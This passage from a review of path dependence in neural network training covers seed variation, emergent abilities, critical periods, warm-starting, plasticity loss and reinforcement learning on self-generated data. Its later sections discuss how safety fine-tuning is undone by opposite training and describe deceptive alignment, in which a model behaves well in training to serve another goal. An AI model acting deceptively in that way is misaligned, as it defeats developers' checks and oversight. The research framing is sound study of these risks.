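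### Repeating the whole of pretraining

The BERT experiments repeated only the fine-tuning of a model from 2018. Later researchers repeated the pretraining of language models from random weights, which shows how much variation arises before fine-tuning begins. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a large public set of such runs. It adds nine new versions of each of five Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 410 million weights, making ten runs per size including the original. Every run used the same text collection and lasted 143,000 steps. The seed determined the starting weights and how the program shuffled documents and packed them into batches.

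Average accuracy was usually stable. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers for their size, both with 410 million weights, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By about step 10,000, κ had settled near 0.5, and it stayed there until the end. If a question has four equally common answers, this means that two networks agree on about 62 per cent of questions.

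In the two outlier runs, summary statistics of the weights began to differ from those of the other runs long before accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict final performance from these statistics with fewer than 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that these networks assign to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

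KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) · log( p(token) / q(token) ),

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If one network gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both would choose the same word, but the divergence is 0.23. The measure therefore detects differences that a comparison of answers would miss.

With five seeds per size, Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases:

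| Steps | What happened to the networks' predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | They stayed close to uniform, and so close to one another |
| 16 to 256 | They converged as all the networks learned how common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They diverged as the networks began to use context |
| 2,000 to the end | They slowly converged again, faster in larger networks |

The loss fell throughout, so the networks moved closer to the true distribution of text even as they diverged from one another in the third phase. The smallest networks barely converged again and finished about as far apart as they started. Across sizes, predictions of common words and of function words such as "the" became similar, but predictions of rare words could end up less alike than before training.

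Runs can keep disagreeing on answers even as their probabilities converge, because many test questions are difficult for small language models, which may give the top answers nearly equal probabilities. Both measures also average over many tokens or questions, which can hide a large difference in one ability.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such differences by training far more seeds on narrower tasks. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. At the smallest sizes, every network failed. At many larger sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of networks that mostly succeeded, another that mostly failed, and few in between.

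Strict scoring could produce the two clusters artificially, because a single wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes smoothly as the network improves, and still found two clusters.

Variation between runs affects how researchers interpret "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Suppose a network scores 95 per cent if it learns an ability and 5 per cent if it doesn't, and the probability of learning it rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 as network size increases.

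| Relative size | Probability of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 23% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 41% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 59% | 95% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 77% | 95% |
| 16 | 0.9 | 86% | 95% |

The average score never rises by more than 18 points from one size to the next. But a researcher who trains one network per size will see only scores of 5 and 95. In about 52 per cent of such studies, the score will jump once, by 90 points, and the researcher would naturally attribute this to a critical size. The jump is most likely between sizes 2 and 4, but it can happen between any two neighbouring sizes. In another 44 per cent of studies, the score will drop at least once as the network grows, and in the remaining 4 per cent it will not change at all.

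Some thresholds are real. In the addition experiment, successful networks appeared abruptly once networks had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer. These thresholds were well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the smallest network that can learn a skill may be much smaller than the one in which researchers first notice it.

Pretraining a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the version with half a billion weights, networks trained from 80 seeds split into two clusters when MMLU made up 10 per cent of the data. One cluster scored near zero because its networks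 did not produce valid answers. The other scored 25 per cent, the level of guessing, or better. With more than 20 per cent MMLU data, all 80 networks scored roughly 25 per cent or better. The clusters therefore mainly reflect whether a network relearned the answer format, which matters much less than whether it knows the material.

### Two rules for forming a question

Networks can also differ because they learn different rules. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb to the front: "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A network might instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" For a sentence such as "The dog will chase the cats that can climb", both rules give the same question. If all the training questions are of this kind, they fit both rules equally well.

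Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained networks to form questions and to copy statements. They showed that the copied statements influence which rule a network learns for forming questions. Statements with a clause in the middle encourage the correct rule, and statements with a clause at the end encourage a simpler, incorrect one. Networks trained on the same mixture from different seeds could still learn different rules.

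Zhao and colleagues repeated this experiment with 80 seeds per setting. When 10 per cent of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, some networks scored 0 per cent on unambiguous test sentences and others scored 80 to 100 per cent. As this proportion increased, more networks learned the correct rule, but some still learned the wrong one even when all the copied statements had a clause in the middle.

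Less expectedly, deeper networks were individually more systematic but differed more from one another. When 90 per cent of the statements favoured the correct rule, the scores of networks with three layers formed a single cluster around 70 per cent. Only a few of these networks scored 100 per cent, and most applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most networks scored 100 per cent and some scored zero.

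These clusters show that the seed can affect which rule a network learns, but a spread across seeds alone does not prove path dependence. A fixed prior that gives both rules substantial probability would also produce two clusters.

### Does scale reduce the spread?

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the networks from the 50 Pythia runs could complete a repeated sequence. Each network saw a sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. Some of the smaller networks had not learned to do this by the end of training. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten networks of each size had, and larger networks learned it earlier on average.

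An ability that appears in ten runs out of ten may still fail to appear in others. If each run had a 26 per cent chance of failing, all ten would still succeed about one time in twenty. The result also comes from a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues compared several copying prompts at 410 million weights, only seven of the ten networks could solve all of them.

For a single ability, the spread should first rise and then fall as networks grow. If a run acquires the ability with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). In the earlier table, this is 0.32 at the smallest size, 0.48 at the second and third, and 0.18 at the largest. Runs of larger networks will therefore differ more if the smaller networks rarely acquire the ability, and less if they usually do.

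The published results fit this pattern reasonably well. Runs of larger Pythia models make more similar predictions. All runs of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored around or above the guessing level on MMLU, under the same training mixture that split the smaller model's runs into two clusters. But harder abilities still vary at sizes where easier ones have become reliable. Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether networks could complete a sentence about two people with the right name. In networks about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million weights), most seeds often lacked this ability.

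Differences between runs that grow with model size may not always reflect a choice between two good solutions. When Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation in real quality across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. Earlier work had suggested that a learning-rate warm-up and longer training at a lower learning rate reduce this instability, so a poor training procedure may be the cause.

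On balance, the evidence suggests that larger networks learn any given ability more consistently across seeds, and that runs differ on harder abilities instead, though nobody has tracked many abilities across many seeds and model sizes. Scale may help less with underspecification. A larger network can find a difficult rule more easily, but when two rules fit the training data equally well, its size gives it no information about which one the developers wanted.

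### Permanent differences and delays

A network that lacks an ability when training ends might have acquired it with more training. Suppose that a network without the ability has the same small chance of acquiring it at every step. If 20 per cent of runs have the ability after a certain amount of training, 36 per cent will have it after twice as much and about 90 per cent after ten times as much. A rise from 20 to 90 per cent across model sizes could therefore occur just because the largest model learns about ten times faster than the smallest. If failure is permanent instead, more training will leave the share of runs with the ability at 20 per cent.

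The repetition results look more like a delay. The ability appeared at very different times in different runs, and Baherwani and colleagues traced this to when several attention heads learned which positions to attend to. When they copied the attention patterns from a checkpoint that had the ability into the previous one, which lacked it, most of the performance appeared at once. In a separate artificial task with long inputs, transformers made no progress in 10,000 steps, but began to learn after about 100 when the researchers biased their attention towards the right positions. These networks had the capacity to do the task but had not yet found the attention pattern it required. However, nobody trained the failed Pythia runs for longer, so it is unknown whether they would have succeeded.

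The BERT networks provide better evidence for lasting differences. Juneja and colleagues followed networks as they learned to recognise paraphrases. Some of the networks that relied on word overlap lay near the boundary between the clusters and drifted towards the better one. Those nearer the centre of their cluster moved further in as training continued. The fine-tuning was short compared with pretraining, so they might still have left with more training.

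One likely reason for the contrast is that only one of the two failures causes errors on the training data. Ordinary text contains many repeated phrases, so a language model that cannot continue them makes avoidable errors, and training to reduce those errors helps it learn the ability. A network that forms questions by the wrong rule still gets ambiguous examples right, so training on them does not correct the rule.

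### Repeated runs at larger scales

Very few public sets of repeated pretraining runs exist for larger models. PolyPythias stops at 410 million weights because of its cost. The largest models in the other sets that van der Wal and colleagues list have about seven billion weights. Madaan and others trained ten models of that size from different seeds, on 210 billion tokens each, but had not released the intermediate checkpoints. None of these sets is close to the scale of the leading commercial models.

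The number of runs needed is as much of an obstacle as their size. If one run in ten lacks some ability or follows an unwanted rule, researchers need 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. Developers who test a single successful run, however thoroughly, learn little about how often other runs would fail.

Replacing a few layers with random weights, as in the Qwen experiment, or repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute than repeating the whole training run. But the resulting networks all share most of one pretraining history, so comparing them doesn't reveal the differences that separate pretraining runs would have produced.

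## Whether later training erases the effects of earlier training

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, so the effects of pretraining matter in the finished model only if they survive the later stages. Earlier training can leave knowledge, a way of representing inputs, and a better or worse ability to learn new things. Later training may erase one of these effects but not another. For example, a network can lose all its skill at an old task and still learn the next task badly because it was trained on the old one.

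### Blurred images and critical periods

A child with an untreated cataract may never gain normal sight in that eye, even after surgery. Biologists call the time when such a deficit does lasting harm a critical period. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They blurred the CIFAR-10 photographs by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained convolutional networks on the blurred images for varying numbers of epochs and then on the clear ones for another 160, so every network had the same amount of normal training.

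If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network finished with up to three times the error of one trained only on clear images. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30, in the middle of the early phase of rapid learning, and little or none later.

Replacing every image with random noise did less lasting damage than blurring, although noise contains no information about the photographs. The harm therefore did not simply grow with the amount of information removed. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images wrongly learns that images have no fine structure. Turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels had no lasting effect.

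To explain the timing, they measured the Fisher information of the weights, using its trace:

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²,

where p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to label y for image x, and the average runs over the images and the labels the network itself would assign. A high value means that small changes to the weights greatly change the output. It rose steeply at the start of training and then fell while accuracy was still improving, and the network's sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. In normal training, the most important connections were in the middle layers. Blur moved them to the top layer. They moved back if the blur ended early but stayed there if it ended late.

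Achille and colleagues found a critical period even when they kept the learning rate constant, though it was longer. A falling learning rate therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the effect, although it does leave a network that trains on blurred images until late with only small steps to recover. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes similar critical periods at a constant rate in networks that combine two views of the same scene.

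Achille and colleagues conclude that no amount of further training can undo the harm done early in training, but their main experiment supports this only for 160 epochs of further training. Ersoy and Wiesner's trapped linear networks needed thousands of epochs to escape, so a much longer recovery phase might have led to a different result.

### Starting from a trained network

A company that receives new data every day would like to update yesterday's network instead of training a new one. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this approach by training networks to convergence on half of a data set and then on all of it. They compared these warm-started networks with networks trained on all the data from random initial weights. The table shows accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 images, in per cent.

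| Model and optimiser | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Three-layer network, SGD | 39.0 | 37.4 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The warm-started ResNets fitted the training data as well as the others but did worse on new images, even when the first stage of training lasted just a few epochs. The effect was much smaller for logistic regression, as one would expect from a model whose loss has a single minimum.

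Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started ResNets matched the accuracy of randomly initialized networks, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with the weights from the first stage, which suggests that later training had erased the first stage's effects.

One likely cause is that new examples produce much larger gradients than old ones. Suppose a classifier's score is positive when it is right, and the gradient from an example with score s has size 1/(1 + eˢ). An old example with a score of 6 has a gradient of about 0.0025, while a new one with a score of −1 has a gradient of 0.73, almost 300 times as large. The new examples dominate the updates, so the network learns from the combined data differently than a fresh network would.

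Ash and Adams' remedy, called shrink and perturb, moves the weights part of the way back towards a random start before each new stage:

θ ← λθ + noise, with λ between 0 and 1.

If λ = 0.3 scales both scores in the example by the same factor, they become 1.8 and −0.3. The gradients are then 0.14 and 0.57, so the second is only about four times the first, and neither answer changes. The method closed most of the gap in accuracy while keeping some of the time saved. It works by erasing the network's confidence, which is one part of its history, and keeping the rest.

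Earlier training can also help a great deal, particularly when new data are scarce. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) pretrained transformers on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on Python code. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining helped as much as adding about 1,000 times that amount of Python. According to their fitted formula, this multiplier shrinks about 6.6-fold for every tenfold increase in the Python data.

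Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining hurt small models once there was enough Python to train them on, an effect they call ossification. Models with a million weights did better when trained from random weights once they had more than about 100 million characters. Some small pretrained models never caught up with those trained from random weights, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size needs to come close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues did not test whether better training settings would prevent ossification, and they note that large models might behave differently.

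### Losing the ability to learn

One change of data lowers a ResNet's accuracy by a few points. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of thousands of changes by training networks on a long series of tasks, all about equally hard. In each task, the network had to tell two classes of ImageNet pictures apart. The networks scored up to 88 per cent on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model or worse. Using a different step size changed when the decline began but did not prevent it.

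This loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks after learning new ones. Dohare and colleagues tested each network only on its current task. Earlier training still affected how well the network learned that task, even though it may have lost all its old skills.

A second experiment compares different histories that lead to the same final data. A ResNet learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, with the old classes kept in its training data. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it did worse, and with all 100 it was 5 per cent less accurate than a network trained from scratch.

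Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem even when the task stays constant, because the data change as the learner's behaviour changes. A simulated ant trained with PPO improved for about 3 million steps on unchanging ground. Its performance then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

In the affected networks, many neurons had stopped responding to almost any input, and the rest had become less varied. In the ant experiment, the weights also kept growing. An L2 penalty on the weights reduced the problem in many cases, as did a version of shrink and perturb that acts at every step. Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, preserved plasticity for thousands of tasks by giving new random weights to a tiny proportion of the least useful neurons at each step. The standard tools Adam, dropout and normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse.

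These experiments show that a network's history can still affect its performance after much further training. They don't show whether two networks that perform equally well differ in other ways because of their histories.

### Reversed task orders, then identical training

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this on two copies of a small convolutional network that started from the same weights. One copy trained for ten epochs on the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and then for ten on 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Mutlu then reset the optimiser's state and trained both copies on all ten digits, using the same batches in the same order.

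He counted a pair as matched once both networks reached 97 per cent accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 updates. To compare their internal representations, he subtracted the average CKA of two layers from 1, so that identical representations score 0. The matched pairs scored 0.139 on average, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for about 3.1 per cent of the images.

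In a separate experiment with five pairs, he extended the shared training to 50,000 updates. The average score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end, but five pairs are too few to establish a real increase. By then the networks were about 98.4 per cent accurate, and the two in a pair disagreed on 2.9 per cent of images. Two networks that are each wrong on about 1.6 per cent of images can disagree on at most about 3.2 per cent, so their mistakes hardly overlapped.

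The result also held when the first two tasks used upright and rotated versions of all ten digits, instead of different digits. All five pairs matched in accuracy, with an average score of 0.162. The networks had also retained much the same information. Mutlu froze them and trained new output layers on their features. The two histories gave almost the same accuracy with 500 examples per digit, but one order was about 0.6 points more accurate with 50, so the history slightly affected how quickly the features could be put to a new use.

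The score of 0.139 does not show that task order has an effect of its own, because Mutlu did not measure how much networks differ when they learn the tasks in the same order but with the examples shuffled differently. The remaining differences do come from history, since two copies with exactly the same history would have stayed identical throughout the shared phase. But a different shuffle might have had as large an effect as reversing the tasks. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training can make a network end up in a different basin.

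The networks were also tiny by current standards, with about 420,000 weights, and they trained without weight decay. Weight decay would slowly remove any difference between two networks that does not affect the loss. At Mutlu's learning rate and momentum, a common weight decay setting of 0.0005 would halve such a difference roughly every 2,800 updates, so almost none would remain after 50,000 updates. But weight decay would not merge two networks that lie in separate valleys of the loss, so repeating the experiment with it would help show which kind of difference he found.

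Part of the persistence may come from neurons that can no longer learn. ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative, whereas the variant LeakyReLU passes a little. With LeakyReLU, the score after 50,000 updates was 0.115 instead of 0.155, and disagreement was 1.4 instead of 2.6 per cent. The score was lower in all five pairs, but the size of the difference varied so much that the usual statistical tests were inconclusive. The work is also recent and by a single author, so it needs replication.

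### The order of the data

Ordinary shuffling is a much milder change of order than reversing two tasks, and it appears to have little effect on a language model's overall accuracy. Repeated runs of the same Pythia model nearly always scored about the same, though they disagreed on individual answers. The trace of a single text can also fade, as it did in Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 runs.

A curriculum arranges the data deliberately, usually from easy to hard. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe evidence that the order and pace of examples can affect how stable and efficient training is. They add that researchers have no agreed method for separating the effect of order from that of the optimiser's memory. Some curricula are easy to overlook. If the random cropping or recolouring of images becomes stronger during training, the data the network sees changes over time, although the underlying images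 stay the same.

The learning-rate schedule can decide whether order matters at all. Take a single weight w that follows a stream of target values y by the rule

w ← w + η(y − w).

With a constant η of 0.01, the influence of each target halves every 69 steps. After 1,000 steps, the first 500 targets together account for less than 1 per cent of the result. If η is instead 1/t at step t, w is always the exact average of the targets so far, so their order doesn't affect the result. If η falls faster, as 1/t², the first target keeps at least half of the influence however long training continues.

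The same reordering of training examples can have a large effect under one learning-rate schedule and none under another. A finding that a curriculum helped, or made no difference, therefore applies only to the schedule used in the experiment, because a curriculum also determines which examples the network sees while the learning rate is high.

Even when the order of training has little effect on performance, a model may retain a record of it. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned language models in six stages, then averaged their internal activations on test prompts about material from each stage. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay on a straight line in the order of training. The direction from the sixth average to the fifth was enough to put the other four in the right order, and the pattern held across separate fine-tuning runs.

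The researchers' tests suggest that this direction encodes how recently the model was trained on the material. The trace could simply reflect ongoing forgetting, with the oldest material forgotten most. It is still a form of path dependence in the representations, because a model trained on the same six sets in another order would arrange them differently.

### Pretraining beneath fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is usually far shorter than pretraining, so many of the effects of earlier training could survive it. Some methods are designed to preserve them. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis note that L2-SP penalises distance from the pretrained weights, and that elastic weight consolidation restricts movement in the directions that mattered most for earlier tasks.

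Without such protection, longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions and about 2 per cent worse on a test of science questions. It then performed about as well as a model pretrained on half as many tokens.

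They explain this by a growing sensitivity to any change in the weights. If random noise of size γ disturbs the weights, the expected loss is roughly

L + ½γ² tr(HΣ),

where H is the curvature of the loss and Σ gives the relative size of the noise in each direction. Pretraining lowers L more and more slowly, while the second term keeps growing. Suppose each doubling of the data lowers L by 0.05, and the damage from noise rises by 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 over four doublings. The first three doublings still help a model that will later be disturbed, but the fourth makes it worse. A larger disturbance reaches this turning point sooner.

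The OLMo checkpoints came from one run, so they also differed in their learning rate when pretraining stopped. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, and lowering the learning rate to zero each time. Longer pretraining still made the models more sensitive to both random noise and fine-tuning. But the researchers did not find the drop in performance in models of 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The drop may appear at that size only with more data, or not at all.

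Ossification and this sensitivity are almost opposite problems. An ossified model cannot adapt enough to new data, while an overtrained one loses too much of what it learned in pretraining when it adapts. In both cases, the length of pretraining affects the model after fine-tuning.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining also pulls a model back after fine-tuning, which they call elasticity. To test the first of its two parts, resistance, they saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then compared training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers with training the earlier one on the later one's. Training on the earlier checkpoint's answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three data sets, though the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.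 A lower loss might also mean only that the earlier checkpoint's answers are easier to predict.

The second part, rebound, gives stronger evidence. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, or of positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

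Their theory compares data sets to springs joined end to end. A disturbance changes the model's fit to each data set in inverse proportion to that set's size, so the fit to a small fine-tuning set worsens far more than the fit to a huge pretraining set. But the theorem assumes a model that fits all the data sets together, regardless of the order in which they arrived. In real fine-tuning, the model trains only on the latest set. The theorem therefore predicts how a model would behave if its training still took all the past data into account, and experiments are needed to test whether real training behaves this way.

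Springer and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation for why safety training is quicker to undo after longer pretraining. If longer pretraining makes every later change more disruptive, this would happen without any pull towards the original behaviour. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on unrelated, harmless data could distinguish the two explanations. If the model is generally fragile, its behaviour should degrade in many different ways, whereas if it is elastic, it should return to the pretrained model's particular answers.

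### A claim of hysteresis

Language models may also fail to recover when a setting is restored. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports such hysteresis in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of fine-tuning a language model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Let m be how far the model has shifted its odds towards the preferred answer, compared with a fixed reference model, on a logarithmic scale. The loss for that pair is

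−log σ(βm), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. Pollanen trained the model Mistral-7B in two ways:

- Path A used β = 0.01 for 200 steps.
- Path B used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200.

Pollanen measured how much more probability each model assigned to correct answers than to wrong ones. The average score on logic questions was +0.29 after path A and −0.12 after path B, and scores for following a required format were also lower after path B. He concludes that training with a high β does harm that persists after β is lowered.

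The two paths differ in β, but path B also has twice as many steps, so another 200 steps at β = 0.01 might have lowered the scores just as much. A run of 400 steps at β = 0.01 would test this, but Pollanen did not include one. Path B also did not begin at the lower setting, raise it and then restore it. A difference that remains after 200 shared steps might still fade with more of them.

The evidence is also thin because it comes from only five seeds and three logic questions. A t-test gave p = 0.032, but a Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave 0.0625. With five pairs, the Wilcoxon test cannot give a lower value, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. In Pollanen's main experiments, which used a single seed, β = 0.01 gave a logic score of just +0.04, so the score varies considerably between runs.

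His reading of β as "alignment pressure" is also open to question. In the usual derivation of DPO, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. A larger β makes the first gradients larger, but they fade at a smaller m, and an optimiser such as AdamW largely cancels differences in overall gradient size. Path B may have damaged the model, but it is unclear whether too much pressure was the cause.

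Ersoy and Wiesner's linear network remains the clearer example, because they measured how long recovery took.

### Training on self-generated data

During pretraining, a model's behaviour has no effect on which text it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and learns from the rewards they receive, so its current behaviour determines what it trains on next. This feedback can amplify differences produced by earlier training.

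Suppose a model answers in two formats and trains in rounds on its own correct answers, each round continuing until its outputs have the same mix of formats as those answers. If the first format has share p and accuracy a₁, and the second has accuracy a₂, each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by a₁/a₂. If the first format starts with 28 per cent of the answers and the second with 62 per cent, but the first is twice as accurate, it overtakes the second in the second round and has about 94 per cent of their combined share after five rounds.

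With fixed accuracies, the more accurate format takes over from any starting share above zero, and history affects only how long this takes. If practice makes a format more accurate, history can also determine which format takes over. For example, with a₁ = 0.2 + 0.4p and a₂ = 0.3 + 0.4(1 − p), where p is the first format's share of the answers, that share grows only if it starts above 62.5 per cent. Below that, it falls to zero, even though the two formats would be almost equally accurate with full practice. Like the two-valley loss, this model has two stable outcomes, and pretraining determines which one it reaches.

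In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models that they pretrained themselves, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The pretraining data included collections of solved mathematics problems in distinctive formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 were written as computer code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 were in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

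A model with 150 million weights that had been trained on all three collections took less than one pass through the problems to start writing almost every answer in the TinyGSM format. Its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. Its answers also became somewhat less varied, and towards the end of training, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 64 attempts fell.

Earlier training can decide the outcome of later training. In one comparison, two models had both seen TinyGSM, but one had seen OpenMathInstruct1 four times and the other eight times. Before reinforcement learning, the first gave 62 per cent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM format, and the second had a similar mix. After the same reinforcement learning, the first used TinyGSM's format and the second used OpenMathInstruct1's.

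In the second model, TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start, but reinforcement learning settled on the format that had started out less accurate. The model ended up less accurate than the first, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training. Neither the initial mix of formats nor their initial accuracies explain this outcome. The additional pretraining probably changed something less visible, such as how quickly each format could improve.

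This was an exception. In most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the format that was most accurate after pretraining came to dominate. Which format dominated also depended on the size of the model. A model with a billion weights, pretrained on the same data, ended up answering in ordinary language.

*Select and Improve* (2026) describes another case in which the current problems matter more than earlier training. Its models had learned more than one style of reasoning in pretraining, and reinforcement learning brought them to nearly perfect accuracy. When 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the problems suited forward reasoning, the models used it in about the same proportion of their answers, because reinforcement learning matched the style of reasoning to the problems.

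Reinforcement learning can also make the loss of an answer format hard to reverse. If a format's share falls to one answer in 10,000, it has about a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts, so the model rarely gets a reward that could revive it. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model counteracts this. When Zhao and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger, some answers in ordinary language survived, and the accuracy of single answers was about the same.

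### When forgetting wins

Later training tends to erase an effect of earlier training if the effect causes errors on the new data and the weights can still move far enough to correct them. For example, a network trained on scrambled labels gets almost every answer wrong once the true labels return, but learning new output weights is enough to fix this. After a long period of training on blurred images, however, a network can fit the clear training images with coarse features and memorisation, which leaves little error to make it learn fine detail.

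The size of the training steps matters as much as their number. Ash and Adams' ResNets lost the effects of their first stage of training when the settings moved the weights far from their starting point, and otherwise kept both its benefits and its harm. Fine-tuning generally uses small steps and little data to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Most of that learning should therefore survive, except where the new data contradict it.

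Only weight decay and the noise of SGD can erase differences between solutions that fit the new data equally well, and this may take longer than any practical training run. When the model also generates its own training data, the differences may grow, because it trains most on the behaviour it already tends to produce.

A network can lose what it learned in earlier training and still be shaped by that training. Dohare and colleagues' networks forgot each task as they learned the next, but they accumulated inactive neurons. An overtrained language model loses old knowledge during fine-tuning because its long pretraining made it fragile. A test of the old skill alone would miss these lasting effects, which would show up in a test of how the network learns its next task.

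## What history dependence implies for AI alignment

Developers can test a model only in situations they know how to create, but they need it to behave well in all the others too. Two models can pass every test for different reasons and then behave differently in use, as the hundred copies of BERT did when word overlap suggested the wrong answer. Alignment researchers became interested in path dependence because it affects which of these models a training run produces and whether anyone can predict the result before the run ends.

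In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) is most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model looks the same during training as one that shares its developers' aims, so Hubinger asks which of the two the inductive bias of training favours. The answer may depend on the path training takes.

### Checks and corrections during training

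*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post by Hebbar and Hubinger, sets out what strong or weak path dependence would mean in practice, including for checks during training. Researchers may be able to work out the goals of a half-trained model but not those of the more complicated finished one. The early check is useful only if the goals then stay the same, so that the final goals are predictable from the early ones. It does not require goals to vary across seeds. If every run acquired the same goal early and kept it, the check would always be right, although examining any other finished run would reveal the same goal.

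Similarly, researchers might have a method for confirming that a model answers questions honestly, but one that works only below a certain level of ability. Confirming honesty at that stage would still be valuable if the model stayed honest as it became more capable.

An early correction works only if training is sensitive to the intervention and the effect lasts and goes in the chosen direction. Changing a single weight in a ResNet has an effect, but not in a chosen direction. Hebbar and Hubinger warn that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to make a model fail, might add only "shallow patches" that later training removes. A trait stable enough to check reliably may also be hard to correct. In the two-valley loss, for example, only a large push has a permanent effect.

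### Consistency between laboratories

If two laboratories follow the same recipe, their runs will still differ in seed, data order and many small settings, and whether their models turn out alike depends on how much each of these differences affects training. A small spread among one laboratory's runs is not enough to show that another laboratory would get a similar model, because those runs all share the same settings.

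If path dependence is strong, laboratories might have to copy a safe training procedure exactly. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that a laboratory could notice a careless copy of the procedure if alignment and ability depend on the same details, because the resulting model would also be less capable. But they think alignment is probably more sensitive to these details than ability is. Standard tests might then show no difference between the models, as with the BERT copies.

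### Designing a prior

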